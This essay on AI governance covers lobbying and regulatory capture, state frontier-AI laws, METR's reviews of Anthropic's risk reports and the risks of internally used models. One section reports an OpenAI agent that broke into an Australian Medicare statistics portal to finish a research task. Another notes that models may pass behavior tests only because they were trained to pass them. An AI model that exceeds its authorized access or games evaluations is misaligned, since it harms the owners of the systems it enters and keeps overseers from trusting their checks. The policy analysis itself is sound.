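In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why oversight of the largest developers could remain useful even as compute needs fall. Greater efficiency lets more people train a model of a given quality, but it also lets the biggest spenders train better models, so they should tend to reach dangerous capabilities first. If they test for these capabilities and report what they find to the government, everyone else has some time to prepare before the capabilities spread.

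The evidence that the most important improvements favor large training runs supports this argument, as does the use of large models to train small ones. But the warning may last only three or four months, which could be enough time to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but not to build vaccine factories. Governments would have more time if developers reported what their unreleased models could do, because the public warning period now begins only when a closed model is released.

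There might also be no warning. Kimi K3 overtook the American companies' models in one set of web programming tests in July 2026, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Web programming is fairly harmless, but an open-weight developer could in principle be the first to reach a more dangerous ability, and might publish the weights before anyone had tested for it. A rule that binds only American developers would not prevent a foreign developer from doing this.

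### Is AI compute different from other computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further than Hooker. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that what people call AI is a range of applications running on the same chips, networks, software and data as everything else. He concludes that a government would have to control all of computing to govern AI as such, and he would regulate particular applications instead.

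Mueller's argument seems wrong about the largest training runs today. A site with 100,000 AI chips differs from ordinary computing, and a regulator can supervise the few companies that own such sites without regulating laptops. The argument is much closer to the truth about running finished models, as the Gemma trial suggests.

Falling compute needs also strengthen Mueller's case over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that even if those needs fall only threefold a year, training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. To keep detecting the same capability, an overseer has to monitor more and more computing power, or monitor very broadly from the start. If the needs fall tenfold a year, monitoring would have to cover groups of just three H100s within four years, and rules that strict would look a lot like the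 control over all computing that Mueller warns about.

Regulating applications of AI works for a bank that uses it to assess loans, because the bank could lose its license. But somebody who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack is already breaking the law and will not register that use. A government would have to catch that person by other means, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### Preparing for capable models everywhere

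Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defenses beyond making the models behave well, and think society's resilience must become central. In practice this could mean repairing software faster or keeping hospitals running through a cyberattack. Such measures work whether the attacker used a closed model, a stolen one or none at all, and don't require finding the attacker's computer.

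But "resilience" is a loose term. ITPro asked more than 50 experts to define it for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they could not agree. The OpenAI Foundation has nonetheless committed $25 billion to the idea. A regulator can check whether a company has reported a training run much more easily than whether a country has become resilient. Defenders may also have to protect thousands of hospitals and water systems, many small and short of money, which raises the same problem as the Victorian workshops.

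Resilience is therefore a weak substitute for overseeing the large developers, but building it is a good reason to oversee them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. People protecting a water system also need to know which attacks have just become easier, and the developer of the newest model will often be the first to find out.

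## Are the few companies that hold the computing power easier or harder to hold to account?

A legislature can easily write a law for the few companies that hold most AI computing power, because it knows who they are. Checking whether they obey is harder, and punishing a company whose products millions of people use every day is harder still. The owners of giant data centers may therefore be hard to control even if the data centers are easy to find.

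### Why a few companies lobby better than many

Lobbying helps every company in an industry, including those that didn't pay for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this makes small groups much better at lobbying than large ones. Suppose that blocking a rule is worth $V$ to an industry and the campaign costs $C$. A company that would receive a share $s$ of the benefit has reason to pay for the whole campaign itself if

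$$sV > C.$$

To use invented numbers, suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $1 billion and a campaign to block it would cost $20 million. If the industry consisted of five equal companies, blocking the rule would save each one $200 million, so any of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With 1,000 equal companies, each would save only $1 million, so none would gain by paying alone. Members of the public have even less reason to pay for a campaign supporting the rule, because it may be worth only a few dollars a year to each person it protects.

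Large groups do sometimes win. American farmers are numerous, yet Congress regulated them less strictly than factories in the Clean Water Act. Olson's explanation was that farm organizations attracted members by offering extra benefits, such as insurance.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves, which is now known as regulatory capture. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were higher in states where many farms had trucks, and lower where trucks competed more closely with the railroads. London's brewers, who won protection from competition, and Chicago's meatpackers, who won free inspection, would fit his theory well.

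AI companies try to influence the rules. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that in 2026 Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, wrote that the bill also seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model's development or release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had played a key role in California's SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

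Capture explains only part of what has happened. Federal inspection may have hurt the big meatpackers' small competitors most, whereas the new state AI laws put most of their duties on the largest developers. The companies also disagree with each other. Zvi notes that Anthropic supports controls on chip exports and that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. And when industry leaders called for regulation in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", as Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports. A government that the companies had captured would presumably have been more polite. (A company may also find it easy to ask for rules that it doesn't expect to get.)

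### Laws for a handful of companies

Three American states have passed laws aimed mainly at the largest developers. Besides the duties already described, California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, although the audits don't start until 2028.

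The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

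| Measure | Status | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Annual independent audits | Law in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 |

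In December 2026, a large AI developer in California had a legal duty to publish a safety framework, but for another year its only obligation to hire an outside auditor would be its own promise to do so.

All four measures are practical because there are so few companies. Six companies can send someone to the same meeting, and a state agency can read six audits properly. The drawback is a threshold like the one Parliament set at fifty workers, except that New York's is based on revenue. A developer that gives its models away could train a dangerous one and still earn less than the $500 million cutoff.

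The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold and ten minutes for a company with revenue of $50 billion. New York's fine is capped however much a developer gains by breaking the law, unlike the fine in the economists' model of tax fraud. These companies may well worry more about bad publicity and angry customers than about the fines.

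### What invited inspectors found

Governments also lack people who understand frontier models as well as the companies do, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does much of the checking. Its work shows that a capable outsider can learn a lot when the company cooperates.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models in use up to July 15. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed its argument about misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that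 their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, because the three reviewers worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not change its conclusions.

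METR later got a much closer look. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because its own models were helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

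Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a better excuse than most companies have for secrecy, but it justifies keeping the evidence from the public and competitors, not from a government office with a legal duty to protect it.

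In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that sets its own threshold is also the first to decide whether it has reached it. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the February report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR based that review on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so the company does seem to respond to criticism from people with no power over it.

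These visits still fall far short of a bank examination, because bank examiners have access by law, whereas METR's access depends on each company's policies. Britain's mill inspectors also had a legal right of entry in the 1830s, and they would have found far less without it. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that a group can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation.

Even with full legal access, auditors would lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A model may do well on a test of its behavior simply because it learned in training to pass such tests. Companies also rarely make safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, considers talk of "auditing" premature. The auditors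 whom Illinois will require in 2028 may have nothing comparable to the standards that accountants use to check a company's books.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records.

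Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI notified Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

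OpenAI told the government it had spent the weeks between discovering the intrusion and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and how the company reported the intrusion unacceptable. He also said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*.

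The breach was a matter of conduct, and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and those of a website that nobody was watching closely enough, so knowing where OpenAI's chips were would not have helped Australia. But the case also counts in favor of concentration, because OpenAI had records of billions of runs, people to search them and a reputation to protect. If somebody had run an open-weight agent on a few rented chips, Australia might never have learned of the breach or who was responsible.

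Existing American laws might not have produced a faster warning. SB 53 mostly limits the term "critical safety incident" to deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Companies also report these incidents to California, which is of little use to the Australian government.

Punishment is uncertain too. An Australian task force is considering whether anyone committed a crime, though police would probably have contacted a teenager who hacked the same portal by now. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

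### Models that never leave the building

The Medicare agent is one example of AI that outsiders can't see. Companies use their newest models themselves before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, a limited set of partners used them to strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks. Holding the models back may have been the responsible choice, but it meant the public could not test them for four months.

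The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has another internal model, Model 2, which it has no plans to release. In its own report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside customers' use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, for several kinds of misalignment. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would therefore miss the internal use that Anthropic considers more dangerous for those kinds of misalignment.

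SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. But these are the companies' own assessments, and Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its older safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

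The Next Web's headline refers to a different lapse that nobody could have seen from outside. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters did not run on contractors' chats. The buildings, chips and power use would have looked the same with the filters on. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. The company deserves credit for that, but its disclosure is not a system of oversight. Technical checks on workloads would not have found the gap either, since at best they can show that a chip is serving a model, not whether a filter is on.

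### More to lose, and more people who might talk

Large companies have weaknesses that small ones lack. They have assets that a court can seize, and they need customers to trust them. Anthropic has also filed with the US financial regulator to sell shares to the public. If it lists, investors could sue it for misleading them with false statements about risk.

Their employees also make these companies easier to hold to account. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the fall of 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes a growing group of staff who have quit in protest. In the tax fraud model, exposure depends on how many people know the secret, and someone in Robinson's role would know it.

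However, he had to leave before he spoke out. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers at about the same time. Zvi says the company felt forced to fire them, so this was not necessarily retaliation, but colleagues may have taken it as a warning. People who resign also take no part in what happens next, and their knowledge goes out of date within months. Robinson concluded that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change in the companies' culture, which is hard for a regulator to inspect.

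Having fewer companies to deal with is perhaps the most solid advantage of concentration. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A small nonprofit could assess four of the most important developers in a single month, but it could not have assessed 400. SpaceX, which owns the largest known site, did not take part, and METR could not make it join because the exercise was voluntary.

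### When the few agree with each other

A handful of chief executives can agree within a day, which helps them coordinate on safety but also makes it easier to collude. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and argue that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable. They also argue, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that antitrust law does not let competitors decide among themselves that competition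 is too dangerous.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But senior staff at several leading developers had already said in July that intense competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. If the plaintiffs are right, the companies can't safely fix that problem by private agreement.

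The case may depend on whether a few public statements amount to an agreement, because US antitrust law does not punish rivals merely for acting alike. Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limits for every large developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on limits among themselves.

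### Reasons to spread computing power out anyway

A country might want more companies to hold computing power even if this made oversight harder. Customers could leave a bad supplier, and new companies could build products that the largest ones had not thought of.

Privacy is another reason to decentralize training. Kryś and colleagues point out that owners of private data, such as conversations, car sensor readings and security camera footage, are reluctant to give it to the big developers. Decentralized training could use this data without moving it to a central company or across a border. They also see cheap, collectively owned models as a possible defense against a future in which individuals and whole countries depend on a few AI providers for economic and political power.

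The most serious worry is that a company or state will control most of the computing power and use it to dominate everyone else. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of computing power could entrench existing inequalities, suppress dissent and lead to bad economic decisions. Corporations might also try to use the regulator's new powers for their own ends. A government that can get six companies to promise safety audits at the White House can also press them to help it watch its critics. The companies might refuse, but that is risky. Amodei says Anthropic's clash with the US Department of War in February 2026 was one of the stands that could have seriously damaged the company.

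Sastry and colleagues reply that governments can design oversight to make abuse harder. They would set legal limits on what a regulator may demand and from whom, and review the thresholds at least once a year. They would let companies challenge decisions in court, protect whistleblowers, and place inspectors general inside the regulator to monitor it. They would also reserve controls on compute for harms too large for any company to pay for afterward. Most of these safeguards are ordinary features of American regulation, so they need no new technology, but they need courts and legislatures that the government of the day can't ignore.

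A more speculative idea is to divide control of the largest training runs. The chips would start only after several parties, such as a regulator, an auditor and an international body, had each approved the job with a digital signature. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one person to open. No company or government could start one of these training runs alone, but each party with a veto would gain a great deal of power, since it could block good projects as well as reckless ones.
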